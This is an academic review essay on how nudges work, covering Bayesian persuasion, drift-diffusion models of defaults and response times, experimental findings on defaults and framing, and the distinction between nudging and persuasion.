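Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask how far someone can steer a perfectly rational person by controlling the information that person gets. They call the two parties Sender and Receiver. Sender cannot pay Receiver or change the options. The model has five steps:

1. Sender and Receiver share a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world.
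2. Sender chooses a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state, and commits to it before learning anything. Receiver knows the rule.
3. A signal comes out according to the rule, and Sender cannot hide or distort it.
4. Receiver updates the prior with Bayes' rule.
5. Receiver takes the action with the highest expected value, given the updated belief. If two actions tie, Receiver takes the one Sender prefers.

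In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both believe 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. He decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, and by law he must report the full result.

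Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and also returns it for 3 in 7 innocent ones. The probability of a "guilty" result is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and the probability that a defendant with this result is guilty is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%, just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. A rule that caught more innocent people would push the probability below 50%, and she would stop convicting anyone.

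The judge follows this evidence rationally but gains nothing from it. She is right in all of the 40% of cases where she acquits and in half of the 60% where she convicts, so she is right 70% of the time. She would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

The only limit that rational updating puts on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs after the signal must average out to the prior. Here she is certain of innocence 40% of the time and puts the probability of guilt at 50% the other 60% of the time, so her average belief is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can produce any distribution of beliefs that meets this condition.

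This gives a way to find the best rule from a graph of Sender's payoff against Receiver's belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for any belief below 0.5 and 1 from there up. If a rule splits the prior into two beliefs, its average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between their points on the graph. The best line for the prosecutor runs from a payoff of 0 at a belief of 0 (certain innocence) to a payoff of 1 at a belief of 0.5. Its height is 0.6 at a prior of 0.3, and would be 0.4 at a prior of 0.2.

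More generally, Sender can gain if Receiver would not already do what Sender wants and a slightly different belief would not change what Receiver does. The prosecutor can then make the judge surer that some defendants are innocent without losing convictions, because the judge would have acquitted them anyway.

### Labels and defaults as rules for sending signals

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes Bayesian persuasion as a popular way to formalise nudges. In this model, the nudge is the sender's rule for what to signal to the chooser. It does not change the options or payoffs, as Thaler and Sunstein's definition requires, but only what the chooser learns.

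A health label is a good example. Suppose 30% of a canteen's dishes are healthy, and a diner will order a dish only if it is at least 50% likely to be healthy. A strict label that marks only the healthy dishes makes 30% of the menu acceptable. A loose label that also marks 3 in 7 of the other dishes makes 60% acceptable, because half of the labelled dishes are still healthy. A canteen that cares only about sales will choose the loosest label that diners still follow.

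The persuasion model fits defaults less well. The judge's verdict flips when the probability of guilt reaches 50%, but the diner's chance of ordering the salad changes smoothly with belief, so the effects of good and bad news roughly cancel out. In the earlier example, half of all kitchens make the salad the default and sell it to 57% of diners, and the others sell it to 34%. The average is 45%, almost exactly what it would be if defaults carried no information. The information therefore raises sales in some kitchens only by lowering them in others.

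On this view, a default may have less effect when the law requires it. If every canteen had to make salad the default, a rational diner would learn nothing from it about a particular kitchen's salad and ignore it. The SECURE 2.0 Act similarly requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol people automatically. If employees stayed enrolled only because they took the default as their employer's advice, automatic enrolment should work less well where the law requires it. But they might also take it as advice from Congress, or stay enrolled out of inertia.

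### Where the fit fails

Kamenica (2019) states that the theory concerns people who understand how the information came about and respond to it rationally. Few diners know a kitchen's rule for choosing defaults. The theory also requires the kitchen to commit to a rule in advance, which kitchens rarely do. Without that commitment, the prosecutor could write the report after seeing the evidence. He would always write "guilty", and the judge would learn to ignore him.

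Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is more common than it looks. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the defendant. Researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want a major medical journal to consider it. A soft drink company that holds a public taste test cannot hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender can never gain more without commitment than with it, so the theory at least sets an upper limit on the sender's gain. A health label with legally fixed cut-offs comes close to meeting the commitment assumption, but a shopkeeper who moves the fruit to eye level does not.

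People do not always take into account how a frame was chosen, even when they are told. Leong told some participants that a computer had chosen the wording of a description at random. A random frame carries no information about the speaker, so a rational listener should ignore it, but the framing effect was just as large. Limiting the speaker's choice of words did not reduce the effect either. The effect disappeared in a repeated game in which one player described things to another and their interests conflicted. Speakers stopped choosing frames informatively, and listeners stopped responding to them systematically. People may habitually read frames as messages because doing so usually works, and they may drop the habit after experience with an opponent but not after reading an instruction.

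A default may also work without conveying any information. *Default pull* (2012) points out that some people may keep it because they are loss-averse, meaning that losses affect them more than equal gains, and giving up the default feels like a loss. Others may not want to spend the time or money needed to switch.

Sender also has to know how Receiver thinks. Robertson reworks the prosecutor example for a loss-averse judge. The prosecutor can still benefit even if the judge is highly loss-averse, but if he underestimates her loss aversion, his evidence will be too weak to persuade her. The optimal rule makes the judge only just willing to convict, so it leaves no margin for error. A nudge designer who followed the theory exactly would face the same risk with every diner who was slightly more sceptical than expected.

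The mathematics also becomes unmanageable when the signal is free text, such as a menu description, because the designer would need a probability for every possible wording. *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, which studies AI agents, avoids this problem by replacing the perfect reasoner with a receiver from a limited class of models.

### When chooser and designer see the situation alike

Szollosi and colleagues take a less formal approach, without equations, and argue that a nudge's chance of working depends on how closely the chooser's view of the situation matches the designer's. The two may disagree about facts, such as whether fatty food is unhealthy, or about how much the issue matters. In the weighted sum, these are roughly disagreements about feature values and weights, respectively.

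On this view, a nudge can work in three ways, depending on how much the chooser and the designer agree. If they largely agree, the chooser has probably just forgotten or not been paying attention, and any nudge can serve as a reminder. If they agree less, the nudge has to persuade, for example by convincing a young employee that pensions matter. If they strongly disagree, only a nudge that implies a threat will work, such as a personal letter about unpaid tax that makes the reader fear legal action. Such a letter is a borderline case of a nudge, because it leaves the law unchanged but raises the penalty the reader expects.

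For retirement saving, Szollosi and colleagues would begin by asking people whether they understand the plan, can afford to contribute and want to. People who answer yes to all three but have not joined need only a reminder. People who lack information may respond to an employer's ranking of the funds. Those who cannot afford to save, or do not want to, would probably join only if compelled.

The last prediction fits poorly with Madrian and Shea's finding that the lowest-paid workers responded most to the default, although they presumably had the least money to spare. Some of these workers may have wanted to save all along, but others may never have thought about the plan, and a default can enrol people who have no view on it. Szollosi and colleagues do not offer a way to measure how much agreement a nudge needs to work, so it is hard to say how strongly such a result counts against their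 view.

Their account is more useful for predicting whether a nudge will work somewhere else. They suggest grouping people by their views, measuring how well the nudge works in each group, and then checking how common each group is in the new place. Suppose, as in the example above, that a default makes diners who care about health 12 percentage points more likely to order the salad, and diners who mostly care about taste 1 point more likely. The average effect is then 8.7 points in a canteen where 70% of diners are in the first group, and 3.2 points in one where 20% are.

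Such forecasts go out of date when people's views change, as views on masks and vaccines did during the Covid pandemic. Szollosi and colleagues therefore think that an average effect from past trials shows only how well a nudge worked at the time. They also advise designers to use methods that could reveal their own errors, since the designer may have caused the mismatch by misunderstanding the choice.

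## The view that nudges bias a choice before deliberation, and how response times test it

In the accounts so far, a nudge changes how people evaluate the options, but it could also act earlier. A diner who finds the salad already ticked on the order form may lean towards it before comparing the options. *Understanding health behavior change by motivation and reward mechanisms*, a review of research on health habits, describes such a proposal, in which nudges move a decision closer to the point where the person picks the preferred option. The proposal relies on the diffusion model, which describes both what people choose and how long they take.

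### How the diffusion model works

In the diffusion model, a person choosing between two options keeps a running total of the evidence for one over the other. Noisy evidence pushes the total up and down until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person then picks the option at that boundary. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares this to a tug-of-war. The model has five parts:

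- The drift rate is the average speed and direction of the evidence. It is large when one option is clearly better and zero when the person is indifferent.
- The boundary is the amount of evidence a person requires before choosing. A wider boundary makes choices slower and more consistent.
- The starting point is where the total stands before any evidence arrives. Moving it towards the salad makes salad choices more common and faster.
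- The noise is the moment-to-moment variation in the evidence.
- Non-decision time covers seeing the options and pressing the button, which take time but do not affect the choice.

The units of evidence are arbitrary, so researchers fix one of these quantities, usually the noise. Suppose the salad's boundary is at +b and the pasta's is at −b. Evidence drifts at a rate v per second, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one second, and the total starts at z. Then

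P(salad) = (1 − e^(−2v(b + z))) / (1 − e^(−4vb))

average decision time = (b(2P − 1) − z) / v

If the total starts at zero, the first formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)). With b = 1 and a drift v equal to half the difference between the two scores, this is the logistic rule. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) likewise note in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that a diffusion model without response times is just the standard model of choice.

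The diner who weights taste at 0.6 and health at 0.4 scores the salad 0.2 points below the pasta. With a drift of −0.1, this diner picks the salad 45% of the time and takes about 1.00 seconds to choose, excluding non-decision time. The diner who weights taste at 0.9 and health at 0.1 scores the salad 2.3 points below the pasta, picks it 9% of the time, and takes 0.71 seconds.

Response times therefore carry information about how strongly people prefer one option. Echenique and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to 100 choices per person between different amounts of money at different times, then used it to predict 40 more. The model got 6% of these wrong on average and did better than a model fitted to choices alone.

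Slow responses can also show who is likely to respond to a nudge, since people who are nearly indifferent between two options take longer to decide. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, used response times from before an intervention to predict which groups would respond to it more, and got most of the comparisons right. They warn that response times also depend on how complicated a choice is. People quickly choose a trip to Paris plus a dollar over the same trip alone, though they value the two almost equally.

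### What choices alone can separate

In the canteen, moving the diner's weights to 0.5 each raised the salad's share from 45% to 62%, and so did a flat bonus of 0.7 points. A pair of equally healthy dishes separates these two explanations better than offering the salad with a bean stew would. Suppose the canteen also sells a curry with a taste score of 8 and a soup with a taste score of 7, both with a health score of 3. The diner picks the soup 35% of the time.

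The canteen now applies the same nudge to the soup. If the nudge works by moving the weights to 0.5 each, the soup's share rises only to 38%. The extra weight on health helps neither dish, and the soup gains only because taste counts for a little less. If the nudge adds a flat bonus of 0.7 points, the share rises to 52%. The two predictions differ by 14 percentage points for the soup, compared with 7 for the bean stew. About 100 choices would give a standard error of 5 points, enough for a good chance of detecting the difference.

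This test can show that there is a constant bias towards the nudged dish, but there are two kinds of constant bias. The diner might find the dish a little more attractive throughout the decision, which adds to the drift. Or the diner might begin with a lean towards it, which moves the starting point. A starting point one third of the way to the boundary has nearly the same effect on choices as a drift bonus worth 0.7 points:

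| | Bonus in the drift | Shifted starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the salad over the pasta | 62% | 62% |
| Chooses the soup over the curry | 52% | 53% |
| Average time when choosing the salad | 0.98 seconds | 0.74 seconds |
| Average time when choosing the pasta | 0.98 seconds | 1.18 seconds |

With a neutral starting point, the model predicts the same distribution of response times for both answers to the same question. A shifted starting point makes the favoured answer faster, because the accumulated evidence starts closer to that answer's threshold.

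A test for a shifted starting point has to compare response times for different answers to the same question. Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable (2022), in *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*, simulated many food choices with a drift made of weighted taste and health. When one food was tastier and the other was healthier, healthy choices were slower on average than unhealthy ones if taste had more weight, and faster if health had more weight. People mostly choose against the attribute they weight more when the two options are close in value, and close choices take longer. A label that only raised the weight on health would therefore make healthy choices relatively faster across a whole menu, which could look like a shifted starting point.

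The starting point can be hard to estimate even with good data. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of similar models of drivers and pedestrians, warns that the starting point, drift, boundary and non-decision time can trade off when researchers fit them. A better fit with a free starting point does not by itself prove that people had a bias beforehand. The evidence for a bias is more convincing if there is an independent reason to expect one, such as information people had before the choice began.

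### Nineteen interventions in one model

*Computational mechanisms for context-based behavioral interventions* (Zhao, Coady and Bhatia, 2022) is the largest study to apply the diffusion model to nudges. In one experiment, 608 people chose between pairs of restaurants that differed in price and user rating. In the other, 627 people chose between health insurance plans that differed in premium and deductible, which is the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes. Each person made 160 choices with an intervention and 160 without it, in random order, with a five-minute break for another task. The two experiments produced more than 300,000 choices with response times.

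The two experiments tested 19 interventions, with about 40 people for each. Some were nudges in the usual sense, which preselected an option, put an orange frame around one, or marked the option that was most popular in a pilot study. Others changed the chooser's situation by making people decide quickly, remember a six-digit number, write about a sad event in their life, or justify one of their choices in writing.

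Zhao and colleagues allowed each intervention to change the starting point, the drift and the boundary. The fitted models closely reproduced how each intervention changed people's choices and response times, with correlations above 0.94 for individuals. The main effects were:

| Parameter | Interventions that changed it |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Social norms and recommendations had the strongest effects, defaults a mild one, and a frame around an option a weaker one |
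| Drift rate | Social norms and recommendations, information about premiums or deductibles, and pictures of money or appetising food |
| Boundary | Having to justify a choice, a hard-to-read font, defaults, and asking which option people liked less all raised it; time pressure lowered it |

Defaults and frames had no detectable effect on the drift. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a default gives an option a head start but does not change people's preferences, whereas a social norm gives an option a head start and also changes preferences.

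Three of the interventions looked almost the same on screen, with an orange frame that meant nothing in one condition, marked the popular option in another, and marked the experimenters' recommendation in the third. The meaningless frame had only a weak effect on the starting point. The other two frames changed the starting point much more and also changed the drift. This is good evidence that norms and recommendations work partly through the information they give people, since drawing attention to an option would have had the same effect in all three conditions.

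The results depended partly on the type of choice. The correlation between interventions' effects in the two experiments was 0.46 for the starting point, 0.39 for the drift and 0.51 for the boundary, so a nudge's effect on insurance choices only roughly predicted its effect on restaurant choices. Time pressure and the memory task moved the drift towards the better restaurant in one experiment and towards the cheaper insurance plan in the other.

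### Whether the weights moved

A change in the drift is not necessarily a change in the decision weights. Zhao and colleagues calculated the drift between a high-quality option and a low-price option as

drift = constant + (weight on quality × difference in quality) + (weight on price × difference in price)

An intervention could change the constant, either weight, or a separate bonus for the option it targeted. The reported drift effect combines all of these into one number, the total change in drift for a typical pair of options. It shows that information about deductibles made people favour plans with low deductibles, but not whether they did so by giving deductibles more weight.

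For the same reason, defaults could change the weights without showing an effect on drift. If a default made people weigh both quality and price more heavily, the two changes could cancel out for a typical pair. For example, if both of the canteen diner's weights doubled, to 1.2 and 0.8, the salad's score would go from 0.2 points behind the pasta's to 0.4 behind. That is a small change in drift, although each feature would matter twice as much. Reporting a separate estimate for each weight would settle whether the weights changed.

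Another problem with the default condition is that people had to press an extra key to reject the preselected option. If the recorded times included that key press, choosing the other option would take longer for a purely mechanical reason. The fitted model could then show a shifted starting point, because choosing the default would be faster, and a wider boundary, because choices would be slower overall. The extra press makes the size of both estimates uncertain, though it cannot easily explain why people chose the default more often unless they also wanted to avoid the effort.

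Zhao and colleagues checked that their method could recover known parameters from simulated data, and that a different model of accumulating evidence gave similar results. They point out that their participants made hundreds of similar choices, and that this practice may create starting points that someone making a single choice would not have. The results may therefore apply better to repeated choices, such as ordering lunch, than to one-time choices, such as joining a 401(k) plan.

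### Whether longer deliberation weakens a default

If a default only moves the starting point, it should matter less when people deliberate for longer, because the head start becomes small compared with the evidence they collect. A bonus in the drift should instead matter more, because it adds up over time. The table shows how often the original diner would choose the salad over the pasta with three different boundaries and the starting point fixed at 1/3.

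| Boundary | Time without a nudge | No nudge | Shifted starting point | Bonus in the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 seconds | 48% | 82% | 56% |
| 1 | 1.0 seconds | 45% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 3.9 seconds | 40% | 49% | 73% |

The prediction holds only if the head start is a fixed amount of evidence. If the head start were instead always a third of the way to the boundary, the nudge would add 17 percentage points at the widest boundary in the table, as it does at the middle one.

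*The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) tested how the time people have to decide changes the effect of a default. Participants earned an extra 10 cents and could give it to charity. The default was to donate for some participants and to keep the money for others. In three of the experiments, some people had two seconds to decide and others had as long as they liked. The table shows the percentage who donated in two of these experiments and in a pooled analysis of 2,359 people, which included several pilot studies.

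| | Two seconds: donating is the default | Two seconds: keeping is the default | No limit: donating is the default | No limit: keeping is the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 people, imagined donation | 73% | 31% | 50% | 57% |
| 222 people | 86% | 32% | 74% | 57% |
| Pooled analysis | 78% | 33% | 61% | 51% |

In the pooled analysis, the default changed donations by 45 percentage points when people had two seconds to choose and by 10 when they had no time limit. The effect without a limit was even smaller in another experiment, with 637 people from a representative American panel, where 66% donated when donating was the default and 64% when it was not.

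The starting-point account predicts this, but missed deadlines are at least as likely an explanation. The page moved on after two seconds, and anyone who had not answered got the default. In the experiment with 222 people, the average recorded time under the limit was 2 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, so many of them probably ran out of time. The 637-person experiment also fits this explanation. Defaults had a larger effect on people who did not know about the limit (65 points) than on people who did (46 points), and people who are unaware of a deadline are more likely to miss it. White and colleagues suggest instead that people who knew about the limit tried to correct for the default's influence. They found that people with little time did not report feeling less able to decide.

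The first experiment recorded how long 122 people took to decide, with no time limit. Donations were higher with the donation default among people who decided in under 1.6 seconds, and lower with it among those who took more than 3.9 seconds. The effect of a biased starting point can fade to nothing but cannot reverse, so it is not enough to explain the lower donations among slow deciders. They may have reacted against the default, or they may have been different kinds of people from the fast deciders.

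Two earlier studies, on light bulbs and hotel amenities, found that time made no difference to default effects. White and colleagues point out that even the fast deciders in the light bulb study took about 20 seconds, and that people in both conditions of the hotel study took about five minutes. An initial bias toward the default is harder to reconcile with the pension plan that Madrian and Shea studied, where employees had months to change their minds and most still kept the default. Such a bias explains their choices only if they never began to deliberate.

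*Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) is a better test of the mechanism, though it does not test a nudge. Chen and Krajbich had 102 people make 200 choices about how to split money with a stranger. In one choice, a person could take 95 and leave the stranger 18, or take 85 and leave 21. People had no time limit for half of the choices, had two seconds for a quarter, and had to wait ten seconds before answering the rest.

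Under time pressure, people who were usually selfish became more selfish and people who were usually generous became more generous. A model without a starting bias predicts instead that time pressure pushes everyone towards 50%, as in the "No nudge" column above. Chen and Krajbich then estimated each person's starting point using only the choices without a time limit. People whose starting point was closer to the generous option were also more generous under time pressure than after a delay, with a correlation of 0.46. For 71 of the 102 people, the model with a biased starting point fitted better than one without. The prediction that the bias fades with time has less support, since the delay did not significantly change the generous people's choices. People may have decided well before the ten seconds were over.

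In *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione (2016) found a similar pattern in everyday tastes. They told 24 people which two categories they would choose from, such as jazz and rock albums, then offered them pairs of items. When people had rated both items equally, they chose the one from their preferred category about 66% of the time, and they were 0.36 seconds faster when they chose it. The bias was smaller in slower choices. A starting point that moved with the strength of the category preference explained the results better than a change in the drift. Another 23 people repeated the task with eye-tracking, and where they looked did not explain the bias.

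Lopez-Persem and colleagues call the item from the preferred category the "default", but nobody had preselected it. Both studies show that people can begin a choice with a bias toward one option that fades as they think, but not that preselecting an option creates this bias.

### Whether a default changes how people value the options

Other evidence suggests that defaults affect the evaluation itself. In *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices*, Sullivan, Breslav and colleagues (2025) combined eye-tracking with several choice models. The best model gave the default option a boost in value, which the paper calls a golden halo. Defaults also changed what people paid attention to. In a diffusion model, a boost in value would change the drift, where Zhao and colleagues found no effect.

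The two studies used different kinds of choice. LSE's *How app defaults nudge everyday choices* (2025) describes people choosing between a healthy and an indulgent snack, or between gift cards for practical and frivolous purchases, with a goal the researchers had suggested. People may judge a snack by a quick impression, which a default could improve, but judge an insurance plan by its printed numbers, which leave less room for a default to make the plan seem better. This is a guess, and testing it would require the same default in both kinds of choice.

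Defaults made people slower across the studies. LSE reports that people took longer when there was a default, and Zhao and colleagues found that defaults raised the boundary. This is evidence against the idea that people use a default simply as a shortcut. A head start also cannot be the whole effect, because on its own it would usually shorten decisions. In the canteen example, it cuts the average time from 1.00 to 0.91 seconds.

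Sullivan and colleagues also found that defaults changed choices much less for practical options than for indulgent ones, and less when the default conflicted with the person's goal. The boost in value may have been just as large in those cases, because the same boost would change few choices if most people strongly preferred the other option.

An apparent shift in the starting point may also arise because one attribute affects the choice before another. Sullivan and Huettel (2021) use a diffusion model in which taste can begin to affect a choice earlier than health. Suppose the diner registers taste 0.3 seconds before health. Until health registers, only the pasta's 3-point lead on taste counts, so the drift is −0.9 and the total moves by −0.27 on average, about a quarter of the way to the pasta's boundary. Fitting a model without this delay could produce a starting point biased towards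 pasta. If a colour code let the diner see each dish's healthiness immediately, it would remove the delay, and a researcher using that model might wrongly conclude that the label had moved the starting point.

The starting point can also reflect a belief. Krajbich explains that in the Bayesian version of the model, the starting point represents what the person believes before seeing the evidence, and the boundaries represent how sure they want to be before choosing. If a diner decides once they are 90% sure which dish is better, and begins by thinking the salad is 68% likely to be better, they start a third of the way from the neutral point to the salad's boundary. A diner who read the default as the kitchen's advice might begin with that belief. A shifted starting point is therefore compatible with the view that nudges carry information, and it does not show that a default works automatically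 or without the chooser's awareness.

Explicit requests can also shift the starting point of a decision. In *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias*, players learned what other players had decided before making their own perceptual judgements, and their starting point was biased towards the others' answers. This bias grew when a prompt encouraged them to agree with the others and shrank when a prompt encouraged them to disagree.

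### What the five accounts predict

Researchers need to combine choices between several pairs, response times for each answer, and questions about what people believe to tell the accounts apart. The table applies each account to the choice between the curry and the soup, which are equally healthy. The diner picks the soup 35% of the time before the canteen nudges people towards it. A real nudge may work in more than one of these ways, as social norms appear to.

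| What the nudge changes | Response times | Soup's share | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weights | The same for both dishes; longer if the scores are closer | 35% if only the weight on health rises; 38% if both weights become 0.5 | No change |
| Attention | As for weights if the nudge highlights health; if it highlights the soup, people look at it for longer | 35% if taste keeps its full attention, lower weight on taste raises it; higher if people look at the soup more | More accurate about health |
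| Cost of thinking | Shorter if people would have checked health anyway; longer if they now start to | 35%, because checking shows that the dishes are equally healthy | More accurate about whatever became easier to check |
| Information | The same for both dishes if the soup seems better; faster for the soup if the news sets a prior | Higher, especially among people who care about the news | A better opinion of the soup, which may outlast the nudge |
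| Starting point | Faster for the soup than for the curry; the effect shrinks with longer deliberation | 53% | No change, unless the starting point reflects a belief |

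## Where nudging ends and persuasion begins

A diner who reads a default as the kitchen's advice forms a new belief about the salad, and changing beliefs is normally called persuasion. One proposal uses the weighted sum to distinguish nudging from persuasion. Under this proposal, persuasion changes people's beliefs about feature values, so a persuaded diner thinks the salad is healthier than before. Nudging and framing change the decision weights, or the attention that sets the effective weights, so a nudged diner gives healthiness more weight without changing their opinion of how healthy the salad is.

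### Beliefs, weights and attitudes

The proposal comes from research on attitudes. In the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen's expectancy-value model, a person's attitude to something is a sum over the properties they associate with it. Each term multiplies how strongly they believe the thing has the property by how good or bad they think the property is. Researchers who study political opinion use a version in which the second number is a weight for how much the property matters, which makes it the same sum the diner uses to score a dish.

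In 1997 the political scientists Thomas Nelson, Zoe Oxley and Rosalee Clawson used this idea to argue that framing differs from persuasion as psychologists usually understand it. A persuasive message gives people new beliefs about an issue, whereas a frame suggests which of their existing beliefs should count most.

Real messages can do both. For each feature, let x be the salad's lead over the pasta and w the weight. If both change, the salad's overall lead changes by the sum over features of

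w · Δx + x · Δw + Δw · Δx

where Δ means "change in". The term w · Δx is the effect of persuasion alone, and x · Δw is the effect of nudging alone. The last term appears only when both happen.

Suppose the canteen convinces the diner that the salad's healthiness is 8.75 instead of 7, and also moves the diner's weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each. The new belief gives the salad 0.7 points and the new weights give it another 0.7. Combining them adds a further 0.175, because the extra healthiness now counts for more. Either change alone would raise the salad's share from 45% to 62%, and together they raise it to 80%. There is no right way to divide the 0.175 points between persuasion and nudging.

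Choices that do not involve the salad can show which change took place. Suppose the menu also has a fish dish with taste 6 and health 6, and the diner initially picks it over the pasta half the time. If the canteen changed only the diner's opinion of the salad, the diner still picks the fish 50% of the time. If it changed the weights, the diner now picks the fish 62% of the time, even though nobody said anything about the fish.

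### Framing a rally and a disease

Nelson, Oxley and Clawson tested their view with local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. People who watched the free-speech version were more tolerant of the Klan. The stories changed how important people thought public order was, but not how readily the ideas of free speech and public order came to mind. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, gave the same results.

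This is evidence against the simplest attention account, in which a story only makes an idea come to mind more easily. It is weaker evidence that importance was the cause, because someone who has just decided to tolerate a rally may rate public order as less important to justify the decision.

New information should have little effect on people who already know it. But a frame changes how much weight people give to relevant beliefs they already hold, so Nelson and colleagues expected well-informed people to be at least as susceptible to framing as others.

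In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) distinguishes framing that emphasises one consideration over another, as in the rally stories, from "equivalency" framing, which describes the same fact in different words. The standard example of equivalency framing is Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that will kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% of participants chose the certain programme, but only 22% did when the outcomes were described as deaths, with 400 people dying under the certain programme.

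The two descriptions in a framing effect state the same facts, so if persuasion changes beliefs and nudges change decision weights, as proposed, the shift in choices must come from weights or attention. Leong's experiments cast doubt on this, because what people inferred from the choice of frame was enough to produce a framing effect.

Explicit information can also override the effect of a frame. Druckman gave students the disease problem, but for some of them he replaced the labels "Program A" and "Program B" with the names of the two American political parties. The table shows the percentage who chose the certain programme.

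| Label on the certain programme | Lives saved | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| "Program A" | 68% | 24% |
| The student's own party | 74% | 59% |
| The opposing party | 29% | 18% |

The frame moved choices by 44 percentage points without party names, and by 15 and 11 points with them. The effect also fell in log-odds, from 1.9 to 0.7 and 0.6. Log-odds adjust for the fact that the same push changes fewer choices among people who already lean strongly one way, so that does not explain the drop. Each cell had only 50 to 65 students, so the exact figures are uncertain.

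### Measuring beliefs and importance together

*More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance* (Slothuus, 2008) challenged the idea that frames do not change beliefs. In 2004, students at Danish folk high schools (colleges that do not award degrees) read a newspaper story about a bill to cut welfare payments after six months. One version had the headline "More people to be forced into jobs" and the other "New bill creates more poverty". A control group read about international terrorism. Everyone then gave their opinion of the bill, rated the importance of five considerations, and said why they thought people end up on welfare. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

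| | Job story | Poverty story |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Importance of an incentive to work | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Importance of nobody living in poverty | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Importance of limiting the cost | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Belief that recipients are to blame for their situation | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Support in the control group was 0.44, so the two stories moved opinion in opposite directions. The stories affected both importance and beliefs. When Slothuus held these constant, the gap in support between the two groups shrank from 0.19 to 0.11, so importance and beliefs together accounted for about two fifths of the effect.

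The stories' effect depended on how much readers knew about politics. The stories moved the best-informed readers only through importance, as Nelson and colleagues would expect of people who already have the relevant beliefs. They moved moderately informed readers about twice as much, through both importance and beliefs. The stories had no clear effect on the least informed readers, though that group had only 49 people.

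The two stories gave the same details of the bill but made different claims. In the job story, the employment minister said that some people flatly refuse to work. In the poverty story, the head of a social services association said that most recipients are motivated but lack the skills employers want. Both claims bear directly on the belief question. The experiment therefore shows that frames of the kind newspapers use tend to change readers' beliefs, but it is not evidence that emphasis alone does so.

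Nelson and Elaine Willey have replied to this kind of finding by restricting the term "frame". They count a message that changes opinion by supplying new information as ordinary persuasion, even if it looks like a frame. Slothuus objects that the same story would then count as a frame for readers who had already thought about welfare and as persuasion for readers who had not, and prefers to define a frame by its content and measure its effect on each reader. Nudges could also be defined in either way. Thaler and Sunstein define them as Slothuus defines frames, by what the designer changes, without mentioning what happens in the chooser's mind.

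### Hard cases

One diner may learn from a true health label in large type that a salad is healthy, while another who already knew this but was not thinking about it is reminded. The attention formula describes both cases in the same way, although the first seems clearly to be persuasion and the second nudging.

The inattentive diner perceived the salad's healthiness as 6.33 instead of 7, and its lead over the pasta as 2.67 points instead of 4. We can describe this as the correct weight applied to mistaken beliefs (0.6 × 2.67 = 1.6) or as a reduced effective weight applied to the facts (0.4 × 4 = 1.6). We can't determine which description is right from any set of choices among the dishes, but we might by asking the diner how healthy the salad is. If the diner says 7 but orders as though it were 6.33, the problem is attention, whereas an answer of 6.33 means the diner holds a mistaken belief.

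A doctor who tells the diner that health matters more than taste raises the opposite problem. The doctor is openly trying to change the diner's weights by giving reasons. The formal proposal would classify this as a nudge, but almost everyone would call it persuasion. Much moral and political argument is also about weights. People who disagree about whether the Klan should be allowed to march may agree about what will happen if it does, and argue only about whether free speech or public order matters more.

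One could defend the proposal by saying that the doctor changes the diner's beliefs about the effects of healthy food. Suppose the diner puts a weight of 0.4 on health because they believe each extra point of healthiness prevents two sick days a year, and they value avoiding a sick day at 0.2 points. If the doctor convinces them that it prevents three, the weight rises to 0.6, though they value avoiding a sick day no more than before. On this view, a change in the weight on one feature is a change in belief about how that feature affects a more basic one, so where we draw the line between persuasion and nudging depends on which features we list.

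This will not work for every argument about weights. The doctor might instead say that the diner is being unfair to their future self. A diner who accepts this may change how much a sick day counts, even though the doctor has made no prediction about sick days.

The default that looks like advice is hard to classify for a different reason. It is a nudge in form, because it leaves the menu and prices alone, but it raises the diner's estimate of how healthy the salad is. If the kitchen preselected the salad to recommend it, the default is also persuasion, defined as an attempt to change beliefs by communicating. If the kitchen did so to use up lettuce, the diner forms the same belief and orders the same lunch, but nobody has tried to persuade anyone. The two cases differ in the kitchen's intentions, which cannot be identified from the diner's weights and beliefs.

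### What philosophers think the difference is

Philosophers have mostly asked the moral question of whether nudging respects people's ability to decide for themselves in the way that giving reasons does. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, complains that many of them build the answer into the definition by describing nudges as ways of exploiting biases or deficiencies. The models have the advantage of describing what a nudge does without judging it. Some of the criteria philosophers propose match the models' parameters much more closely than others.

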